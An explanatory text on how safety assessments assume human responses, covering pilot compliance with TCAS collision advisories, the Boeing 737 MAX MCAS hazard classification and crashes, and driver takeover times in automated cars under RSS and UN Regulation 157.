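A 10-second delay still leaves the aircraft well outside the 100-foot zone, so the pilot in this encounter can respond somewhat later than the model assumes. That margin disappears if the other aircraft starts climbing at 900 feet per minute as the advisory sounds. It rises 375 feet in 25 seconds, so even a pilot who responds after 5 seconds ends up only 86 feet above it, inside the protected height. If ACAS X strengthens the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute after 12 seconds, and the pilot responds within 3 seconds at g/3, the aircraft gains another 154 feet and the separation is 240 feet. A pilot who responds slowly to both advisories may still end up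 inside the protected height.

The Boeing's crew at Überlingen followed their advisory but began descending more slowly than the model assumes. They switched off the autopilot after about 2 seconds, faster than the model requires, but then pushed the nose down gently, at around a tenth of gravity. The aircraft reached a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute about 14 seconds after the advisory, compared with about 8 in the model. The copilot was out of his seat when the advisory came, and a separate caution signal sounded during the descent. The model does not account for an absent crew member or for several alerts at once.

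### What radar recorded over Europe

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, has measured how pilots respond in practice. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022, edition 2.2) used 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering over nine million flight hours. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder also sends the details to the ground, so the researchers could compare the advisory with what the aircraft did next.

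The study found 1,256 first advisories, or roughly one for every 7,000 flight hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every ten years. The study examined the 1,176 that lasted at least 8 seconds, but 144 of them could not be scored because the radar messages lacked the necessary speed limits.

Michalski and Drozdowski scored the responses in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the speed the advisory requires. Method B calculates the vertical speed the aircraft could have reached, starting from its vertical speed when the advisory was issued and assuming that the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity. The table shows the results for climb, descend and level-off advisories after 8 seconds.

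| Advisory | Number | Followed (A) | Opposite (A) | Followed (B) | Weak (B) | No response (B) | Opposite (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 42% | 63% | 28% | 4% | under 1% |
| All three | 1,029 | 38% | 34% | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% |

Most of the remaining responses were too weak under method A, and a few were excessive under both methods. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, was last revised in March 2025 and still uses this study's overall results to summarize how pilots respond.

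### Why the scoring method matters

The methods disagree most about opposite responses, the most dangerous kind. A third of pilots seem to have flown the wrong way under method A, but hardly any under method B. Most of the gap comes from aircraft that were already moving fast when the advisory came.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when its crew gets an advisory to climb. The model's acceleration, a quarter of gravity, changes vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. After 5 seconds of reaction time, the pilot has 3 seconds left before the 8-second mark and can change the speed by at most 1,448 feet per minute at that acceleration. The aircraft is then still descending at 52 feet per minute, so Method A counts this as an opposite response, although the pilot has followed the model exactly.

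Method B also allows a tolerance of 300 feet per minute for errors in the radar data. With method B, this pilot would count as following the advisory if the aircraft were descending at less than 352 feet per minute after 8 seconds. By 12 seconds, the aircraft has had time to turn its descent into a climb, and method B requires it to be climbing at more than 1,200 feet per minute.

Level-off advisories show the same effect. Many aircraft that method A scored as opposite were climbing or descending at over 2,000 feet per minute when the advisory came and hadn't finished reducing that rate. Under method A, the share of all advisories that pilots followed rises from 38% at 8 seconds to 55% at 12 seconds, close to method B's 54%. The later figures leave out advisories that had already ended.

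The study's first edition, in 2020, used only method A, and others repeated its figures. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), warned that crews had manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Many of those crews had been slowing a climb or descent. Michalski and Drozdowski think method A may overcount opposite responses, but say confirming this would require data recorded on board. IATA now recommends method B to airlines.

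Method B is also the better test of a safety guarantee, because it uses the pilot model's delay and acceleration. In the proofs, an excessive response counts as following an advisory, so the condition on the pilot held in about 59% of these cases, and in 35% of those with climb and descend advisories. These pilots were using TCAS. Crews may respond differently to ACAS X, but they would get the same kind of instruction and have the same time to act on it.

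The result is worst in the situation of the worked example. Of 38 aircraft flying level when an advisory to climb or descend came, two followed it under method B, 11 responded weakly, 24 did not respond measurably and one moved the wrong way. The choice of method cannot explain the low compliance, because the two methods hardly differ for level aircraft. However, the sample is small, and radar doesn't show whether the crew could see the other aircraft or had a good reason to stay level.

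The radar also updates only every 4 seconds, so an advisory may have begun a few seconds before it was recorded, and pilots may have had more time to respond than the scoring assumes. The software that smooths the radar tracks may lag behind a sudden change in vertical speed, which would make pilots look slower than they were.

### How dangerous the poor responses were

A weak response to an advisory usually does no harm, because most advisories in the study were instructions to level off, and those aircraft were typically going to pass 1,000 feet apart anyway. In the earlier risk formula, the assumption fails often, but the probability of harm given failure is low. Blajev and Drozdowski, in *TCAS RA not followed*, give an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and say better compliance would reduce it further.

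The results are less reassuring for close encounters. Michalski and Drozdowski examined cases in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Under method B, seven responses to climb and descend advisories counted as following the advisory, and these crews passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of about 460 feet. The 26 crews who did not respond averaged about 280 feet, and one of them passed within 24 feet vertically. Two crews moved the wrong way and had vertical separations of 129 and 69 feet. Part of the difference may arise because crews who can see the other aircraft are more willing to let it pass close by, and the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

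Advisories that strengthen or reverse an earlier one matter more, because TCAS issues them when the first manoeuvre isn't working. Most of the 169 second advisories in the study weakened the first, but 31 strengthened or reversed it. By method A's standard, crews followed only 11 of those 31 correctly, and another 18 responses were too weak or in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski did not apply method B to second advisories, so it is unclear how many of these crews responded within the assumed 3 seconds and with the assumed acceleration of g/3.

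Eurocontrol's review of serious incidents suggests that the rare failures can be grave. It covered 90 en-route cases where aircraft came too close, seven of them in the most severe category. In two of those seven, a crew had not followed its resolution advisory, and Eurocontrol said only luck prevented a collision.

### Why pilots do not follow advisories

The radar study didn't investigate reasons, but a survey at the end of 2016 did. Blajev and Drozdowski report answers from 3,800 pilots, of whom 37% had experienced a resolution advisory in the previous five years. Of those, 15% said that they had not followed one. They gave these main reasons:

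| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| They could see the other aircraft and avoid it | 45% |
| The advisory was short | 15% |
| They were close to the ground | 11% |
| They were on a parallel approach to another aircraft | 5% |
| They did not trust TCAS | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Distrust of TCAS was rare. Most of these pilots may have trusted the system in general but still preferred to rely on what they could see at that moment. Questionnaires tend to miss this difference between trusting a system and relying on it.

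Looking for the other aircraft is a poor substitute for following the advisory, because the crew may spot the wrong aircraft or misjudge where it is going. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had the Boeing in sight, and the navigator said it would pass beneath them. In one incident that EUROCONTROL describes, a crew ignored an advisory on approach because they could see a light aircraft, which then turned and descended towards them. Another crew got an advisory to descend while the other aircraft was climbing from below, but did nothing because they believed descending towards it would increase the risk.

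Visual contact probably doesn't explain most of the radar results. In the survey, 46% of the advisories that pilots did not follow precisely, or could not follow, came less than 3,000 feet above the ground, compared with 14% of those they followed. But in the radar study, compliance with climb and descend advisories was also poor above 29,000 feet, where aircraft close on each other faster and are harder to see in time.

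The survey and the radar data also differ on how often pilots fail to comply. EUROCONTROL estimated from the survey that pilots do not follow about 11% of advisories, but the figure from the radar data is 45% by method B. Earlier studies had given anything from 1% to 35%, depending on the definition and on whether researchers searched incident databases for keywords or examined the flights directly.

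Most of the difference probably comes from weak responses. In the survey, 46% of the pilots who had not followed an advisory said they had made no manoeuvre, and 35% said they had climbed or descended too slowly. Applied to the 11%, these shares would mean that about 5% of advisories got no response and 4% got a weak one, compared with 9% and 31% in the radar data. Pilots generally know when they have ignored an advisory, but a pilot who has pushed the nose down gently may believe they followed it.

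### Training, feedback and autopilots

Training is the usual recommendation, and the federations of pilots and controllers both called for more of it after the radar study. In the survey, 75% of pilots who had followed their advisory had trained with TCAS in the previous six months, compared with 64% of those who had not followed it precisely or had been unable to. This offers some support for the recommendation but doesn't show that training caused the better responses, since airlines that train often may also differ in other ways.

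How crews practise may also matter. Among pilots who had not followed the advisory precisely, 58% had known in advance that their simulator session would include one, compared with 46% of the others. A pilot who expects an advisory can rehearse the manoeuvre but gets little practice at reacting to a surprise, and advisories in service are nearly always a surprise. EUROCONTROL argues that training could work because one type of case is so common, the one in which the crew sees the other aircraft. The training would have to persuade pilots to follow the advisory even when they can see the other aircraft.

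Feedback from flight recorders is better suited to weak responses, because it can show pilots a shortfall they didn't notice. An airline can compare the recorded vertical speed at the moment of the advisory with the speed 8 seconds later, score the response and discuss it with the crew. IATA planned to add method B to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025, and SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) offers a way to score individual responses. Drozdowski and Michalski note that airlines regularly check their crews this way but typically keep the results to themselves, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the feedback helps.

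The third remedy is to let the autopilot fly the advisory. Airbus offers this as part of a function that also guides pilots who are flying by hand. An autopilot that responded at once would gain 586 feet in the worked example, 125 more than the standard pilot, and it could apply the full quarter of gravity every time. EUROCONTROL's 2017 study examined what could limit the damage once a crew fails to follow an advisory correctly, and it identified only this measure. The study analysed scenarios rather than comparing flights with and without the function. The radar study found little difference between aircraft types, but it didn't record which aircraft had the function.

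Automatic response would replace the assumption that pilots react within 5 seconds with the assumption that they leave the autopilot on and don't override it. Both crews at Überlingen switched off their autopilots to descend by hand, and a crew who believed that the controller had priority could do the same today. Bainbridge's argument applies here too, since pilots whose autopilot normally flies the advisory will be less prepared when they have to fly it themselves.

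Airbus has another function, TCAS Alert Prevention, that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. This could help indirectly, because pilots who get fewer advisories when they are about to level off anyway have less reason to treat the next one as a false alarm.

None of this helps if TCAS is off. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,715 (1.4%) with TCAS switched off, out of service or not installed. On another 696 flights (0.6%), it was in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories. They believe the most common reason was that the crew had selected the wrong setting. The crew may not notice, because the display still shows surrounding traffic.

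## Assumptions about pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, respectively, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, false readings from one sensor activated a flight-control function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Unlike pilots who receive a collision advisory, which includes an instruction, the crews had to work out for themselves what was wrong and what to do. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise the problem and respond immediately, but its simulator tests did not include the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off.

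### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high. Boeing countered this partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both accident investigations, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original design.

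MCAS moved the stabiliser only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle-of-attack reading from just one sensor exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again 5 seconds after they released the switches. To prevent this, they had to disconnect the electric trim motor with two cutout switches, then trim the aircraft by hand.

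Partial corrections were therefore risky. If each MCAS input moves the stabiliser 10 steps nose-down and the pilot reverses only 8, then after five rounds the stabiliser is 10 steps too far nose-down, as if the pilot had ignored one input.

### How a hazard gets its class

Boeing based its case for MCAS on an engineering assessment, not a mathematical proof. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revised certification rule, defines such an assessment as a "structured process" for identifying the risks in a design and showing that its systems meet safety requirements. Engineers list the ways a function can fail and judge how severe each failure would be. They then work out which faults could cause each failure, and how often.

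The severity class determines how often a failure is allowed to happen. The table gives the classes in *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's current guidance. The last column applies the limits to a fleet that flies a million hours a year.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed rate per flight hour | In the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times a year |
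| Major | Significantly more work, or much smaller safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 | 10 times a year |
| Hazardous | So much work that nobody can rely on the crew to do it properly | About 1 in 10 million | Once in 10 years |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | Once in 1,000 years |

The strictest limit goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together, which they divided among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions. In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

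Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard. The permitted probability of a major hazard is 10,000 times higher than that of a catastrophic one, and a single fault is allowed to cause it. If Boeing had classified this hazard as "catastrophic", it could not have let one sensor activate MCAS.

Classifying the MCAS hazard as "major" already assumed that the crew would cope, because the aircraft will crash if MCAS keeps moving the stabiliser and nobody intervenes. The assessment therefore depends on pilots' behaviour in the same way as the proofs about ACAS X do, although its reasoning is much less formal.

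The reliability required of crews can be calculated from how often a hazard occurs. Suppose a major hazard occurs at the highest allowed rate, once in 100,000 hours. For it to cause a crash no more than once in a billion hours, at most one crew in 10,000 could fail to cope. If the hazard were 100 times rarer, up to one crew in 100 could fail. Engineers don't normally calculate this figure, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors.

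### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing told the NTSB that it used four assumptions in its MCAS tests, based on FAA guidance, and that it applied them to flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming.
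- Pilots follow the procedures they have memorised for dealing with the failure.

Boeing concluded that pilots would treat continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure whose procedure includes setting the cutout switches.

The NTSB's account does not define "immediately" in seconds. Certification practice used a three-second figure for some tests of out-of-trim aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the certification of the MAX, recommended reviewing that figure (Abbott, 2021, *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*). The panel also recommended establishing appropriate times for pilots to recognise and react to a failure.

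Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering flight simulator. The test moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column get heavier. Boeing wanted to study pilots' response to the movement regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate the false sensor reading or the warnings that would come with it. In 2016, after Boeing decided to revise MCAS for lower speeds, pilots assessed the hazard in the simulator again, and its rating stayed "major".

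Leaving the warnings out of the tests undermined the hazard classification, because whether a hazard is rated "major" or "hazardous" depends partly on the crew's workload. The tests could not show whether the full set of warnings would overload a crew.

### What the crews faced

The NTSB compiled the events of both flights from the preliminary accident reports.

| What the crew saw, heard or felt | Boeing's simulator tests | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
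|---|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning, heavier column, nose dropping | Yes | Yes, more than 20 times | Yes, three times |
| Stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall | No | From liftoff | From shortly after liftoff |
| Airspeed on the captain's side too low, with a "disagree" alert | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altitude on the captain's side too low, with a "disagree" alert | No | Yes | Yes |
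| Master caution light | No | Not reported | Yes |

Technicians replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left sensor the day before the crash. Indonesian investigators quoted by Medcom.id said that the new sensor read 21° too high and that the installation test did not reveal this. On flight 610, the stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway and continued almost continuously. Four seconds after takeoff, the first officer called out that the airspeeds disagreed, with 164 knots on the left and 173 on the right, according to the accident summary *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*. The first officer then asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed.

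The crew was already dealing with an apparent stall and contradictory instruments before MCAS first acted. Its first input lasted 10 seconds, and the crew reversed it only after it ended. They kept the flaps extended for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from acting, but then retracted them. Over the next six minutes they countered repeated MCAS inputs, but the last few only partly.

On Ethiopian 302, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5°, about 59° above the right one. The first MCAS input lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to counter it about 12 seconds after it started. After the second input, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as Boeing had assumed they would. But the stabiliser was still too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, two brief electric trim inputs indicate that the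 motor was connected again. MCAS activated 5 seconds later, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

The day before flight 610, a different Lion Air crew had landed safely with the same faulty sensor. After several MCAS inputs, the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They also had an extra pilot in the cockpit. Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, asked in Fortune (2018) why one crew could cope and the next could not.

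Two of the three crews known to have faced this failure crashed. Even the crew that landed safely let several inputs pass before using the switches, which was not how Boeing had assumed pilots would respond. If only one crew in 100 failed to cope, the chance of at least two failures among three crews would be about 3 in 10,000. This calculation treats the crews as independent and would be misleading if other crews had handled the same failure unrecorded, but it is still strong evidence that Boeing's assumption was wrong.

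### Testing under the workload that the failure creates

A simulator study supports an assumption about pilots only if the pilots in it face the workload that the real failure would create. Boeing's test of MCAS gave pilots the easier task of recognising one fault when nothing else seemed wrong. It should have started with the false sensor reading and included every warning that followed from it. Pilots would then have had to identify the trim problem while the stick shaker warned them of a stall, which pilots normally prevent by lowering the nose. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their responses.

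Abbott reports that a US Department of Transportation committee called for tests with multiple failures and with trained pilots who represent those expected to fly the aircraft. The pilots should not know which failure is coming, because they would react faster if they expected it, as they do with collision advisories in training. Researchers could time the first correct action, check whether pilots reverse the whole movement, and use the NASA-TLX to compare workload with and without the extra warnings.

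Even a realistic test cannot confirm a very low failure rate without a very large number of crews. If 300 crews all cope, the data are still compatible with one crew in 100 failing (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 crews. Finding a bad assumption takes far fewer. If a third of crews would fail, a test with ten crews has a 98% chance of including at least one that does.

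Relying less on the crew is safer. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It also activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, so pilots no longer have to counter it repeatedly.

### How much weight to give training and design

Investigators agree that the design contributed to both accidents, but they disagree about how much the crews' performance mattered. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) blamed Boeing alone, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB objected that Boeing had given all operators information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash. It also found that a bird had most likely struck the sensor, and that the Ethiopian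 bureau had omitted the evidence.

French investigators noted that the captain had tried to engage the autopilot below the airline's minimum height and had left the automatic throttle on, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*. The first officer had about 300 hours of experience and seemed "overwhelmed" from the moment the stick shaker started. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought such problems contributed even more to the accident sequence than the design did.

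Indonesian investigators found fault with Boeing, the airline and the pilots of Lion Air 610. The captain had shown poor technique in a stall exercise in 2015. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the investigators nevertheless recommended that Boeing design for "a larger population of flight-rated pilots".

Better training might have saved both flights, but evidence of weak crew performance also counts against Boeing's assessment, which assumed that the crews airlines employ would respond correctly. The French investigators suggested that the captain's early attempt to use the autopilot was a sign of stress that had built up since the stick shaker started. Boeing's tests had not included the stick shaker.

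Telling pilots about the problem did not prevent a second crash. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, adding the effects of a false sensor reading and an instruction to leave the stabilizer trim switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches, but the trim motor was reconnected before the final dive.

### What US rules now require

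In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to reconsider their assumptions about pilots to account for every alert a failure could set off. It also called for validated methods of testing those assumptions and cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44704*, makers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew, submit its safety assessment, and describe it in the flight manual. Each knowing violation can cost them up to $1 million. Congress also told the FAA to require "realistic pilot response times" in safety assessments of significant design changes, and to give its staff access to the underlying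 assumptions.

The FAA revised its guidance in 2024. Manufacturers may still count on pilots to deal with a failure, but that reliance should be consistent with service experience and acceptable human factors evaluations. If manufacturers cannot validate a critical assumption, they should add a safety margin or show that the conclusion holds without the assumption. The guidance is voluntary, but a manufacturer that uses another method must still convince the FAA that its design complies with the rules.

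A stricter provision in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless the manufacturer has shown that it used realistic pilot response times, based on tests, analysis or other technical validation. The ban takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations following an expert review of such assumptions, and the law still contained that condition in January 2026. The FAA's 2024 rule on safety assessments lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, none of them from the 2019 report.

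In October 2022, during certification of the 737 MAX 7, the FAA told Boeing that its documents lacked information about human factors assumptions in catastrophic hazards, Aviacionaldia (2022) reported. The agency also asked Boeing to reassess its claims that some of these hazards involved no such assumptions.

Another law, from December 2022, covers the warnings themselves. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* explains that, once the FAA has approved certain improvements, the law restricts the operation of MAX aircraft that lack them. The improvements include an additional, calculated estimate of the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. A December 2025 notice, summarised by PRIA (2025), describes the FAA's plan to evaluate them for the 737-10 and all other MAX models.

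Manufacturers have also begun to develop the test methods that the NTSB asked for. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page lists a method for predicting crew errors, published in December 2024, and a guide to selecting representative pilots for tests, published a year later.

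## Automated cars that hand control back to the driver

In some automated cars, the person who has to take over may be watching a film, whereas the 737 MAX crews were trained pilots already at the controls when the trouble started. Drivers need nearly 3 seconds on average to act on a request to take over, and some need far longer, so the safer designs keep the car driving while it waits for them. Cars that need constant supervision often don't give drivers this time, and people have died when drivers stopped watching the road.

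### Supervised and self-driving systems

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. UN Regulation 171 treats driver control assistance systems as Level 2 because they perform only parts of the driving task. Despite their names, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems.

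A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions. The driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals. Automated lane keeping systems for motorways are the main example. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page, such a system performs the driving task "instead of the driver". A Level 4 car needs no backup driver within the conditions it is built for.

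A safety argument for a Level 2 car has to assume that the driver will notice a problem without being told. For a Level 3 car, it has to assume that the driver will respond to a request to take over, and engineers can at least measure how long that takes.

### The safe following distance in RSS

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because test driving cannot show that a car's accident rate is very low. To support a claim of one death per billion hours, a car would have to cover about 30 billion miles, and it would have to start again after any change to its planning software.

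The first RSS rule is not to hit another car from behind. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)}

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s for a machine |
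| a_accel | The most the rear car may accelerate while responding | 0 |
| b_min | The least the rear car brakes after responding | 6 m/s² |
| b_max | The most the front car brakes | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's. The values are illustrative, since RSS leaves them for regulators to choose.

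The proof is by induction over time. A rear-end crash can happen only after the gap has become unsafe. From that moment, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a_accel for ρ seconds, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula makes the gap just large enough for this response to prevent a collision, so the car reaches its next safe moment without hitting anything. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and the one for cars driving towards each other, which requires both to brake.

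The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max or reverses. With a b_max of 10 m/s² instead of 8, the machine in the example would need a gap of 45 metres instead of 34. Assuming unlimited braking would mean treating every car ahead as stationary, which would increase the gap to 90 metres, too much for normal traffic. RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash, not that it will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it. A passenger might choose a different specification.

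### What a human response costs in metres

With a response time of 0.5 seconds, the example car needs a gap of 15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 metres. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. If a person had to brake, the car would need a gap of 81.6 + 75 − 56.25, or about 100 metres. That is 67 metres more, or 30 metres for every extra second of response time. If the car could also accelerate at 2 m/s² during the response, the two distances would be 39 and 137 metres.

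Suppose instead that the car keeps the 34-metre gap meant for automated braking but leaves the braking to a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to respond. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it about 2.9 seconds later, with a speed difference of about 80 km/h. The calculation favours the driver, because it assumes that the request to take over comes the instant the front car brakes and that the driver's first press of the pedal gives full braking.

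A car that sets its following distance by its automated system's reaction time has to keep reacting that quickly until the driver is ready to take over. The UN's rules for Level 3 cars require this.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system must avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in too closely. At 60 km/h, it must follow at a distance of at least 26.7 metres. With the braking values above, RSS would require 14 metres for a machine and 51 metres for an average driver. The UN's minimum distance is therefore ample for the system but about half of what the driver would need.

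When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over:

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and turns off films and other entertainment on its own screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include one the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded |

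The system keeps driving throughout. In the minimum-risk manoeuvre, it turns on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It can start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², a total of 524 metres. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the request early enough to leave that much room. For roadworks or a lost load, it only has to do so when it detects the problem, and the car could be much closer by then. The regulation therefore also requires the system to be able to stop for a blocked lane by itself.

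### How the car checks that a driver is available

The car must issue a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also check for signs that the driver could take over, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a transition demand.

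If a driver falls asleep just after passing a check, the system may take 30 seconds to detect this, followed by 15 seconds for the warning and at least 10 for the transition demand. The car could travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before it starts to stop, which is acceptable only because the system is still driving.

The regulation also distinguishes holding the wheel from paying attention. If the driver takes the wheel after a request, the system may switch off only once it confirms that the driver is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, or has their head turned towards the driving task. But drivers who hold the wheel and brake harder than the system can take over without passing this check. This exception is sensible in an emergency, but it also lets a startled driver take control before looking up.

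### How long drivers take

The average of 2.72 seconds comes from a 2019 analysis of 129 studies. It is an average of means that ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, typically when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10% of its travel.

How quickly drivers take back control depends on traffic and on what else they are doing. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 in dense traffic. In another, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds and older ones 4.3. Takeover times in real cars have also differed from those in simulators. Across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, probably because test drivers are paid to watch the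 road. That average would be a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

The slowest takeover times matter more for safety than the average. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been reading a newspaper were slower and varied more than those who had been monitoring the system. Across the experiment, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017), Stanton said the challenge for designers is "accommodating the full range of response times".

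The share of older readers who would take longer than 10 seconds depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Their mean takeover time was 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a symmetric bell curve, about one in 1,000 would take longer than 10 seconds. But takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side, and with a lognormal distribution, a common shape of that kind, the share would be about one in 80. A manufacturer that tested 20 people would probably see nobody that slow under either assumption.

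Given these results, the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157 look reasonable but not generous. Many experiments have given drivers 7 seconds, and some researchers found that this left them with little awareness of the situation. Studies recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, which on average left 6 seconds between the driver's first input and the point where the system reached its limit. Drivers who take longer than 10 seconds are not necessarily in danger, because the car then starts to slow down by itself. A long time budget can also cause problems, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers get worse again when the time budget is unnecessarily long.

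### Touching the wheel before looking at the road

A driver can take over quickly without having looked at the road. *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover* reports a simulator experiment that recorded when people pressed the takeover key and when they looked back at the road. Between 18% and 26% of those who were still busy with another task pressed the key before looking, so for a moment neither the car nor the driver was watching the traffic. When the car had first asked people to start monitoring the road, fewer than 3% took over before looking.

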